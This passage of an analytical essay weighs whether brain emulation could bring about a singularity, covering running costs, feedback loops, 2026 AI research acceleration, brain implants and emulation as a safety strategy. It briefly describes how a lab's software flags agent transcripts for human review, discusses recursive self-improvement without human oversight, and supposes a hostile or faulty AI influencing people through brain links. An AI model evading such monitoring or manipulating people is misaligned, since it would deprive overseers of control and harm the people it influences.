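At $2 per chip per hour, the memo's range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Its central estimate of 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. In 2008 Hanson guessed that the first extra copy would cost only millions of dollars, and the millionth perhaps thousands or less.

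Running the emulation faster would reduce the cost per hour of thinking, but the practical limit is about five times human speed. The program updates its neurons every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and all the chips must finish one update before starting the next. Each update takes about 11 microseconds of calculation. At five times human speed, 20 microseconds are available, which leaves some time for communication. At ten times, only 10 are available, which is too short for the calculation alone. An hour of thinking at five times human speed would cost $8,000. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, according to the memo, so an emulation would be 40 to 200 times as expensive.

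*The Age of Em* assumes a very different relationship between speed and cost. Hanson expects cost to be proportional to speed over a huge range, and emulations to typically run at 1,000 times human speed. Grace (2015) explains in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* that an emulation running twice as fast needs about twice as much computing power but the same amount of memory. On the memo's hardware, memory is already the main cost at human speed, so the first fivefold increase in speed is almost free. A thousandfold increase would need machines of a quite different design. Slower machines wouldn't prevent an economic boom, because Hanson thinks faster minds would add little to growth, but they would be a bigger problem for an explosion led by research.

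The supply of chips would also limit the number of first emulations. The memo uses a forecast of 40 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2026. All of these chips together would run 2,000 copies, and 1% of them would run 20. At five times human speed and without rest, 2,000 copies would do as much thinking as 42,000 people working 40 hours a week. That would be a valuable addition to the world's millions of researchers, but it would fall well short of a singularity.

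### When would a copy be cheaper than a person?

Suppose that an emulation has to cost no more than $40 an hour to compete widely with human workers. Its cost must then fall from $40,000 by a factor of 1,000:

log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 halvings

If the cost halves every two years, this takes about 20 years. Other rates give very different waits:

| Time for cost to halve | Years from $40,000 to $40 | Years from $8,000 to $40 |
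|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 8 |
| 2 years | 20 | 15 |
| 3 years | 30 | 23 |
| 5 years | 50 | 38 |

The price of memory matters most here. Grace wrote in 2015 that the costs of memory and computing had fallen at roughly similar rates, but neither trend has to continue.

These waits start from 2026 prices, not from the first emulation. If costs halve every two years, a first emulation in 2048, in line with Schons's optimistic date, will cost about $20 an hour to run. One made possible by advanced AI in 2034 will cost $2,500 an hour. High running costs are therefore a strong objection to a singularity soon after the first emulation if emulation comes early, but a weak one if it comes late.

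Bostrom expected the amount of warning to depend on which technology matured last, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*. If computing is the last obstacle, the first emulations will be slow and expensive, which will give society years to adapt. If brain modelling is last, there may already be enough cheap hardware to run millions of copies. Hanson argued similarly in 1994 against trying to delay emulation, because a later transition might be more sudden.

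Better software could also shorten the wait. Hanson, quoted by Shulman, expects engineers to find "several orders of magnitude of efficiency gains" easily at first, with further gains quickly becoming harder. A hundredfold saving would cut the cost from $40,000 to $400 an hour. If the cost then halved every two years, it would reach $40 in less than seven years. Such savings may be possible. The memo cites an estimate that 10¹⁵ calculations per second would be enough to match the brain's abilities, while its own efficient emulation needs 300 to 1,000 times as many. However, much of that saving might come from replacing parts of the emulation with simpler programs, and nobody knows whether the result would still think like the original over months or years.

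### Would the feedback keep going?

For copies to cause an explosion, their research has to reduce costs faster than further reductions become difficult. Suppose that emulations do all the research on making emulation cheaper, with a fixed budget. Each time the cost halves, the budget pays for twice as many researchers. Let f be the factor by which each halving requires more work than the one before. If the first takes T₀ years, then after n halvings the next one takes:

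Tₙ = T₀ × (f ÷ 2)ⁿ

Progress speeds up if f is less than 2 and slows down if it is more. If the first halving takes two years, ten halvings take about 7.5 years when f is 1.5 and 227 years when f is 3.

Nobody knows the value of f for emulation. Hanson expects easy gains followed by hard ones, which suggests that f would be low at first and higher later. That would mean a burst of progress rather than an endless explosion. A burst could still make copies cheaper than people. In reality, the budget would also grow if copies became profitable, which would help keep the process going.

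A handful of copies could not start the loop, though. Twenty emulated engineers would add little to the work of the existing chip industry, so the industry's ordinary progress would first have to bring down the cost of emulation.

### Could the copies learn and improve?

According to the memo, an emulation whose synapses never change would probably behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but not much longer. Its owner could keep restarting it and giving it written notes, as a person with severe amnesia might rely on a diary. This might work for checking a short calculation, but it would not work for a problem that takes weeks to understand.

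If scientists knew the rules of plasticity, adding it would only roughly double the memory and calculation needed for each synapse, by the memo's estimate. Errors in the rules would be a more serious problem, and could leave the emulation with altered emotions and a reduced ability to learn, much like someone after long-term drug use. However, unlike a person who wants a backup, a company can test many versions and copy only the one that works best, even if it no longer closely resembles the original person.

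Making a copy more intelligent than its original would be harder. If engineers can emulate a brain without understanding how it produces thought, as Sandberg and Bostrom suggest, they could succeed and still have little idea which connections to change. *The Age of Em* assumes that only a limited set of adjustments would be useful.

Shulman's answer is trial and error. Researchers could give copies the software equivalent of drugs, surgery or genetic changes, and see which ones improved. Most would probably end up impaired or mentally ill, but a single success could be copied without limit. This is plausible for small improvements. At first it would also be extremely expensive, since testing 1,000 copies for 30 days would cost:

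1,000 × 720 hours × $40,000 = $28.8 billion

At $40 an hour, the same test would cost $28.8 million. Serious attempts to edit emulated brains would therefore probably come after a large fall in costs and could not have caused it.

### How much would experiments slow things down?

Fast digitised minds would still have to wait for physical work, just as advanced AI would when digitising a brain. If a new chip takes two years to design and one year to manufacture and test, instant design would make development only three times as fast. Drug trials and factory construction would cause similar delays.

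Better theories can avoid some of this waiting by reducing the number of experiments needed. Work on emulation software is also mostly free of physical delays, because its experiments run on computers. But these experiments would compete with the emulations for the same chips, and testing an emulated brain's memory over a simulated year would take more than two months at five times human speed.

The economic version of a singularity depends less on scientific discoveries, since factories could multiply using existing designs, but building them would still take materials, energy and time. A doubling time of a few weeks would require nearly all the physical economy, including mines and power stations, to expand at that pace. The 18-month doubling time in Hanson's cautious model is easier to believe, though the economy would still be growing about ten times as fast as it does today.

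### The conditions for a singularity

Four conditions would have to hold for emulations to transform the economy:

- An emulation can learn and stay sane for at least as long as its job requires.
- It costs less to run than a person with the same skills, and no other machine does the work more cheaply.
- Computers keep getting cheaper, or the copies' own research makes them cheaper.
- Robots can do most of the physical work.

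Governments would also have to allow copying on a large scale. Hanson doubts that a ban would last, because some country would allow copying anyway, and Shulman argues that such a country could quickly become far more powerful than its rivals. A ban would be easiest to enforce while each copy needed thousands of chips, and much harder once a copy could run on a small machine.

If all these conditions held, output could plausibly double every year or two, which would be a singularity in the sense of change too fast for earlier experience to be a guide. For Good's intelligence explosion, the copies would also have to learn how to improve their own brains or design a better kind of mind, because a million copies of an engineer are no cleverer than the engineer. A large, fast and tireless workforce would have a good chance of succeeding eventually, but the ability to copy a brain does not guarantee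 it.

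## Does a singularity need digitised brains?

Only Kurzweil's kind of singularity, in which people merge with machines, needs digitised brains or much better brain implants. An intelligence explosion, or a point beyond which the future can't be predicted, could come from artificial intelligence alone, and in 2026 AI is already speeding up AI research. AI that matches people will probably arrive before the first emulation of a human brain. Emulation is therefore unlikely to cause a singularity, and it would probably come too late to make one safer.

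### The argument from slow brain science

People who doubt that a singularity is near often point to the state of neuroscience. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A singularity needs machines at least as intelligent as people.
2. Engineers can build such machines only by copying the brain or by understanding how it thinks.
3. Without help from very advanced AI, both are many decades away.
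4. A singularity is therefore many decades away.

Step 3 is reasonable, but step 2 is not. Allen and Greaves relied on something close to step 2 in 2011, when the brain was the only known example of general intelligence. But copying the brain is only one possible route, and the developers of large language models took another.

If either AI or emulation could set off an intelligence explosion, the earliest possible date is the earlier of the two:

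T_explosion = min(T_AI, T_emulation)

If AI capable of starting an intelligence explosion arrives in 2035, the timing of the explosion doesn't depend on whether the first brain emulation comes in 2050 or 2125. Slow brain science would delay the explosion only if AI stalled below human level for decades, because emulation would then be the main alternative.

| Kind of singularity | What it needs from brain science | Effect of slow brain science |
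|---|---|---|
| Good's intelligence explosion | Nothing, if AI can do AI research | None, unless AI stalls |
| Vinge's limit to prediction | Nothing, if something else changes the world fast enough | Closes off some of Vinge's four routes, but not the two that rely on computers |
| Kurzweil's merger | Fast two-way interfaces, or emulations that preserve a person's memories and character | Delays it |

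The second row has the weakest requirements. Vinge expected the limit to come from superhuman intelligence, but a large enough number of merely competent machines could also change the economy faster than anyone could foresee. The sceptics are largely right about the merger, because Kurzweil's singularity can't happen without his interfaces and backups, however clever the machines become.

### AI research in 2026

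In 2026, AI systems that were not copied from brains solved major open problems in mathematics. This is the best evidence that AI does not need a copied brain, because it shows they can do original work at the highest level in at least one field.

Good's feedback loop requires AI to be skilled at AI research in particular. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces a measure of how much of that research the company's Claude models do. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise, and Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own. The share it led had been under 1% in February, according to the Chinese technology site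 IT之家 (2026, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*).

To produce the figure, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into 378 detailed types. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each type, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. An obvious weakness is that the company's models were rating their own contribution. The figure also doesn't directly measure speed, and AI could lead many tasks without making the whole project much faster.

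Researchers at Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's finding that the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

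METR's tentative estimate is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. If the pace has doubled, it would have risen to only 1.2 times the old one without AI:

2 − (0.8 × 1) = 1.2

But the estimated acceleration varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR also says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

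For one doubling to lead to an explosion, each gain must speed up research by more than the next gain becomes harder. Emulated researchers would face the same test. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers from a "naive extrapolation" that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without human help, may be less than a year away. That is possible, but METR also judged that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model.

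In a companion review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Good's loop has therefore probably begun, although people still do essential parts of the work. Brain scans and implants have contributed almost nothing to it.

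### Reasons to expect slower change

There are better reasons to doubt a fast singularity than the difficulty of copying a brain. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society and keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the technology will. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They treat such delays as problems to work on, and ask how regulators and researchers could make testing faster.

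Their position builds on an earlier essay by two of them, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. *AI as Normal Technology* counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. Electricity changed nearly everything, but rebuilding factories around it took decades.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they asked AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. The mathematical results fit this pattern, since a computer can check a proof, and so does METR's caveat that its estimate may apply only to well-specified tasks.

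This is a serious objection to an early intelligence explosion, because somebody has to decide which research is worth doing. But much of AI research does have measurable results, such as a lower error rate or a cheaper training run, and AI might improve a great deal by pursuing those alone. The objection about organisations applies mainly to Vinge's limit to prediction. A laboratory could go through an intelligence explosion while hospitals and courts changed slowly, at least for a time.

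Forecasters disagree about the dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected AI to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, while the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests, expected this by 2047. Both dates are conditional on this happening this century.

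The panel answered in April and May, before METR's assessment. The panel's milestone is also much harder to reach than what an intelligence explosion requires, because AI would have to beat good lawyers, teachers and managers as well as AI researchers, whereas an explosion could start with AI research alone. A forecaster could, without contradiction, expect AI to take over AI research in 2030 and the last office job in 2050.

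*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* shows how unstable such dates are. Between two surveys a year apart, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Rewording a question can shift answers by 10 to 15 years. Prediction markets and models based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s. The review suggests that planners should revise the assumptions behind the later dates if AI automates more than half of AI research. Claude's 26%, a slightly different measure, rose by about 25 percentage points in six months.

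### Which will come first?

Forecasts for AI run from the next few years to about 2050, and those for a human emulation run from the late 2040s to about 2125. The two ranges overlap slightly, because the slowest AI forecasts meet Schons's optimistic date of the late 2040s. The 2026 memo on emulation therefore goes slightly too far in concluding that there is essentially no overlap. But Schons's schedule depends on tens of billions of dollars that nobody has committed, while companies are already spending far more than that on AI. Hanson's 1994 scenario, in which uploads come first, now looks unlikely.

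The order matters because emulations would have to compete with AI for work and chips. By the memo's estimates, the 20,000 chips needed to run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. An AI model can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents. If an emulation took three hours to write the same document, running it for that time would cost $120,000, more than a million times as much.

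Emulations will get cheaper, but AI probably will too. Emulations also have a permanent disadvantage, because much of the brain's activity goes to tasks such as balance and digestion, which are unnecessary for office work. Hanson's economy of copies could still arrive, with AI systems as the copies. People would then want emulations mainly for reasons that depend on a particular person, such as survival or companionship.

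### Would a digitised brain be a sign of a singularity?

If scientists digitised a human brain in the 2030s, AI would very probably have done most of the work. A working emulation would then be evidence that a singularity was under way, even though it had not caused one. The strength of the evidence can be estimated with Bayes' rule. Let S be a singularity that is under way by 2039 and E a human emulation by the same date. For illustration, suppose that:

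- the chance of S is 20%;
- if S happens, the chance of E is 30%, because AI could do the research but might have other priorities;
- if S does not happen, the chance of E is 2.4%, the share of successful runs that ended before 2040 in Sandberg's Monte Carlo model.

The chance of a singularity, given an emulation, is then:

(0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.024) ≈ 76%

Without an emulation by 2039, it is:

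(0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.976) ≈ 15%

On these numbers, an emulation would raise the chance of a singularity from 20% to 76%, but the lack of one would lower it only to 15%. People who treat the lack of brain uploads as a strong argument against a singularity therefore give it far too much weight.

An emulation would also be a late sign of a singularity, because machines able to work out the learning rules of neurons and run tens of thousands of microscopes would already have changed other sciences. If people had digitised the brain themselves through a long and lucky research programme, the emulation would provide little evidence about AI. A generic model as fluent as a chatbot would not count as an emulation, for the same reason that a simulated fly playing a video game does not.

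### Does brain research speed up AI?

Brain science has given AI some of its basic ideas. Artificial neural networks began as simplified models of neurons, and the networks that first recognised images well had a layered design inspired by the visual cortex. Since then, most progress has come from more data, more computing power and better training methods. By the memo's estimate, spending $100 million on emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by about a day.

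That estimate assumes the future will resemble the past. Neuroscientists might still discover how people learn so much from so little data, which would be very valuable to AI developers. The company Flourish, which has reportedly raised $500 million, is collecting brain data to look for the brain's "core algorithm". If it succeeds, brain research could speed up an intelligence explosion long before anyone has emulated a brain. But AI has advanced so much by other means that a singularity does not seem to depend on such a discovery.

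### Merging with AI

Elon Musk has argued since before Neuralink's first operation that people should respond to AI by joining with it. He says even a well-behaved superintelligence would leave ordinary people behind. People can absorb a lot of information through their eyes but can send it out only slowly, by speaking or typing. Musk thinks a fast implant would remove this bottleneck and let people keep up. According to Vance, "the Merge" is a Silicon Valley term for the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one.

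Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar case in a 2017 blog post. He thought a merge was probably the best available outcome, because two species that both want to be dominant will conflict. He defined merging more broadly than Musk, to include becoming close to a chatbot as well as having electrodes in the brain. Altman later co-founded Merge Labs, which announced in January 2026 that it had raised about $250 million from investors including OpenAI. The company aims to communicate with neurons through ultrasound and engineered molecules, so that users would not need electrodes in their brain tissue.

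The weakest part of Musk's argument is the idea that a slow connection is what holds people back. Suppose that someone spends an hour on a task with an AI system, including ten minutes of typing. An instant link would save the ten minutes:

60 ÷ 50 = 1.2

The person would work 1.2 times as fast. They would still spend the remaining 50 minutes reading, thinking and deciding, which the implants tested so far do not speed up.

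Anthropic's attempts to supervise its AI agents illustrate the problem. IT之家 reports that the company analysed over a billion agent decisions from August 2026, or about 370 per second. Software flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look and passes about 50 of them to people. Implants could let staff open the transcripts faster, but staff would still have to understand them.

Kurzweil's stronger version of merging, in which remote computers do some of a person's thinking, would avoid that limit. But if machines did 99.9% of the thinking, it is unclear why the biological 0.1% would remain in control. The person might experience the machines' conclusions as their own. A link that can write to the brain would also give a hostile or faulty AI a new way to influence people.

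Merging with AI is also unlikely to be ready in time. Neuralink has only just begun its pivotal trial, for people with severe paralysis, and nobody has shown that an implant can make a healthy person think better. Neuralink's medical progress is impressive, but it is too slow to keep up with AI systems that are improving twice as fast as they were a year ago.

A more modest proposal is to use brain-computer interfaces to train AI. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes a group that wanted to test many such ideas at once, for under $1 million per experiment. One idea was to train AI in a way that discourages internal states unlike any found in a human brain. Another participant wanted to use the interfaces to collect richer human feedback than a typed rating. However, present implants sample so few neurons that they would capture little of what a person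 values.

### Emulation as a safer route

Thirty researchers met near Oxford for the Foresight workshop because some of them hoped emulation could reduce the danger from AI. Nobody knows how to guarantee that an artificial mind will share human values. The argument is that an emulation would have them from the start because it copies a human brain. If emulations came before AI or soon after it, trusted people could run as software and help keep other machines under control.

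The workshop's organisers said that the strategy would work only under three conditions:

- AGI is not extremely close.
- A concerted effort could greatly speed up emulation.
- Speeding it up would not create other risks or ethical problems.

The first condition looks less likely to be met than it did in 2023. Lisa Thiergart, one of the speakers, had already cut her estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five, which would mean 2028. The second depends on very optimistic plans. Robert McIntyre, of the brain preservation company Nectome, suggested that a human brain could be uploaded within five years, and that scanning every synapse would take a year and cost less than $100 million. At today's prices, a human connectome would cost about a thousand times as much.

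The 2026 memo rejects the strategy for reasons of timing, cost and trust. Even with superintelligent help, the first emulation would probably arrive at least a year after AGI, and the most important decisions about AI might already have been made by then. Jacob Cannell told the workshop that emulations must cost no more than AGI to be economically viable. On the memo's figures, they would cost far more.

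An emulation might not be trustworthy, although trust is supposed to be emulation's great advantage. According to the memo, an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might behave as if it were drunk or insane. Making it superintelligent would change it far more than any drug does. Even a perfect copy of a decent person might not stay decent with enormous power and no body. Developers can also inspect and test an AI model more easily than a copied brain.

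This reply is persuasive about the first emulations but too generous to AI. People have thousands of years of experience with human motives and hardly any with those of artificial minds. If a copy were known to be accurate, many would reasonably trust it more than a machine of unknown character, but establishing its accuracy could take years. The workshop's third condition also raises a problem, because Robert Long described emulations as an easy case for moral concern. Copying people to use as guards or test subjects would seem to conflict with the human values the copies were meant to protect.

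#### Would a pause in AI development help?

Scientists would have more time to emulate a brain if governments stopped AI development. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, his colleague Kaplan (2026) writes that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and supports work on shared measures for pacing AI. But a slowdown of a few years would not give scientists enough time to emulate a brain unaided.

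The memo therefore considers a global moratorium that begins after AGI, with existing AI helping to build emulations over T = 12 months. It estimates that $100 million spent in advance would shorten this by Δ = 0.3 months. If the moratorium has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, the earlier start matters only if the collapse falls in the time saved:

V ≈ hΔ × e^(−hT)

V is largest when h is 1/12, so that the moratorium lasts a year on average:

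V = 0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%

The memo puts the chance that emulations would be useful at 10%, and the chance of a moratorium in that case also at 10%. Multiplying all three probabilities gives less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that the money would make the difference. The inputs are guesses, but they would have to be too low by a large factor for emulation to be a leading safety strategy.

#### Could the research do harm?

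Some people who fear AI go further and argue that emulation research is harmful on balance, although they would welcome a finished emulation. Their argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can go straight from no emulation to a complete one. Researchers will first learn to copy parts of the brain, such as the way a neuron learns.
2. Any part that contributes to human intelligence could make AI more capable.
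3. AI companies are better than brain scientists at turning such discoveries into products, and the discoveries will leak.
4. A project that solves most of the problem but not all of it will therefore strengthen AI without producing a trustworthy human mind.

Filling the gaps with machine learning would make this worse. Training a component to be useful is much easier than making it work like the human one, so the result could become more capable and less human. Leaving learning out of the emulation would avoid revealing the brain's most valuable methods, but an emulation that stays coherent for only a minute would be little more useful than a language model.

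The argument against emulation research applies most strongly to work on how neurons learn. It applies less to connectomics because a wiring map need not reveal a learning method, and proponents accept that such maps may be an exception. The argument also assumes that superhuman AI would probably be disastrous and that AI developers still have something important to learn from the brain. The faster AI improves without neuroscience, the less a partial emulation could add to it. Rapid AI progress therefore weakens both the case against emulation research and the case for using emulation as a safeguard.
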